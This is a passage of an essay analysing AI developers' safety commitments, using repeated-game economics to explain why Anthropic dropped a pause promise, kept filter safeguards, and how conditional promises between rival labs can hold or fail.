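The statement had little visible effect on investors. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day, in the largest share sale of its kind. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* suggests that many safety organisations also avoid criticising Anthropic because they hope for funding or jobs from the company and its founders. If so, few people are willing to sacrifice their own interests to punish a broken promise, which is another example of the second-order free-rider problem.

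### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, published almost a year before Anthropic's February revision, explicitly allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have really changed and say publicly that it is making an adjustment. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

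The last condition sets a minimum level of safeguards, but that minimum depends on the least careful developer. Suppose five developers have safeguards rated 10 and a sixth releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. If all five had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above 3. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, so outsiders would need to see its evidence to challenge that decision.

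Both OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's 2025 footnote depend on how much danger a second careless release would add. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one poorly protected model, so a second may add little danger. The argument for matching a careless rival is much weaker for loss of control than for some kinds of misuse, because each developer's model can escape control separately. If each of five careless developers had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one would be almost 10 per cent, yet every company could truthfully describe its own share as small.

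### When keeping a promise pays

Economists use repeated games to work out when a promise can last without a court to enforce it. Suppose two developers promise each other to test every new model for an extra month before release. If both keep the promise, each earns 10 per round. A developer that breaks it reaches the market first and earns 16 in that round. The other then stops trusting it, neither does the extra testing, and both earn 6 in every later round. The developer that broke the promise therefore gains 6 once and loses 4 in each round after that.

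The promise holds if

gain now < loss per later round × δ / (1 − δ)

where δ is how much the next round matters compared with this one. It is lower when a company is impatient or the race may end soon. With δ = 0.8, the later losses are worth 4 × 4 = 16, which is more than the gain of 6, so both developers do better by keeping the promise. It stops being worthwhile when δ falls below 0.6.

Each of the following changes is enough to break the promise in this example:

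| Situation | Gain now | Loss per later round | δ | Value of later losses | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 4 | 0.8 | 16 | Holds |
| Finish line is closer | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | Breaks |
| A new rival never promised | 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | Breaks |
| Investors reward an early lead | 18 | 4 | 0.8 | 16 | Breaks |
| Only a 25% chance of detection | 6 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 on average | Breaks |

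A developer has less reason to keep a commitment for the sake of future cooperation if it expects AI to take over AI research soon and the winner to keep its lead. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company was pursuing AI that improves itself because it saw this as the only way to stay at the frontier, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. If two developers both know exactly which round of cooperation will be the last, the commitment can fail much earlier. Neither has a reason to keep it in the last round, so neither can be rewarded there for keeping it in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

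In the example, a new rival takes 3 per round from each developer that spends the extra month testing. Keeping the promise then earns each of them 7 instead of 10, only 1 more than giving up on it. The original two developers are as trustworthy as before, but each has less to lose if their cooperation ends.

**Investor pressure.** Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the company's value when it made its pause promise, about $4 billion, with its value when it dropped the promise, $380 billion. Anthropic had closed a $30 billion funding round 12 days before that policy revision. Tech Trenches doesn't claim that the money caused the change, and at a company growing this fast, almost any later decision would coincide with a higher valuation. Still, a larger company has more revenue to lose in a pause, and its investors expect more of it.

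A developer has less reason to keep a promise when a breach is unlikely to be discovered. Suppose it would gain 6 by breaking the promise and lose 16 if the breach were discovered. With a 25 per cent chance of discovery, the expected loss is only 4, so the promise holds only if the chance exceeds 37.5 per cent. A missing safety report is easier to notice than a carelessly run test, so companies probably have less reason to keep promises about the quality of their tests than promises about publication.

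Anthropic's 2023 promise was weaker than the one in this game because no rival had agreed to pause in return, so none could threaten to drop its own commitment if Anthropic broke its word. Anthropic did risk losing the trust of staff, customers and allies, and it may have expected to lose less of that trust by withdrawing the promise early than by breaking it during a crisis.

### Commitments kept at a cost

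Anthropic did follow its policy in May 2025, when it applied the level 3 safeguards to a new model. It couldn't show that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, but it couldn't rule this out, and the policy required it to act as if the model had. The safeguards include filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. In tests that Anthropic published earlier that year, filters of this kind added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run a model. Anthropic later described the overall costs as reasonable.

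In a second case, Anthropic lost an important customer's goodwill by refusing to remove some restrictions on the US military's use of its models. By November 2026 it was still in a legal battle with the government over them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic itself all moved away from earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

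Amodei gives other examples, including the delayed release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these choices were expensive, but he thinks other considerations compelled the company to make several of them.

In the repeated game, a promise is easier to keep when a company would gain little by breaking it. Filters have a fairly predictable cost, and a company can keep selling its model while using them. A pause has no fixed end, and its cost grows with every model that competitors release. This may explain why Anthropic kept its commitment to use filters but withdrew its commitment to pause.

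Yet on 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote that safety and security measures needed to keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The decision complicates the view that the company would never hold back alone. But a pause in general release need not stop training or internal use, which matters if the main worry is AI that speeds up AI research. Competitors also could not count on the pause beforehand, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

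### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional promise can be more believable than an unconditional one because the company making it is less likely to regret it. "We will pause if you do" never requires the company to pause alone, and it offers a rival something in return for pausing. Likewise, in the repeated game, each developer keeps testing only while the other does. OpenAI told reporters in September that it had discussed a pause with companies including Anthropic and Google, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). The companies would have had little reason to hold those talks if each had already promised to pause regardless of what the others did.

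Conditional promises can leave everyone waiting. If two developers each promise to be careful once the other is, both can remain careless without breaking their word. To avoid this, one of them has to go first, or both have to start on an agreed date.

The condition may also be too strict. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors applies only if all of those with highly capable models have strong safeguards, so one competitor without them is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic also needs strong evidence of those safeguards, so a careful but secretive competitor could have the same effect unless outsiders verified its safeguards.

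Mistakes are especially dangerous when several companies have linked their promises. Suppose five developers each stop being careful as soon as any one of them appears to cheat, and each honest developer has a 5 per cent chance per quarter of appearing to cheat. The chance of a year without a false alarm would be only 36 per cent. After one error, each company that stopped being careful would confirm the others' suspicions.

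A milder rule would limit the damage from one careless rival. A developer could shorten its own delay from two months to one instead of abandoning it, and restore the full delay once the rival improved. It could also make its promise depend on most of its competitors keeping theirs, rather than all of them. One company could then still gain something by cheating, but this would no longer release the others from their promises.
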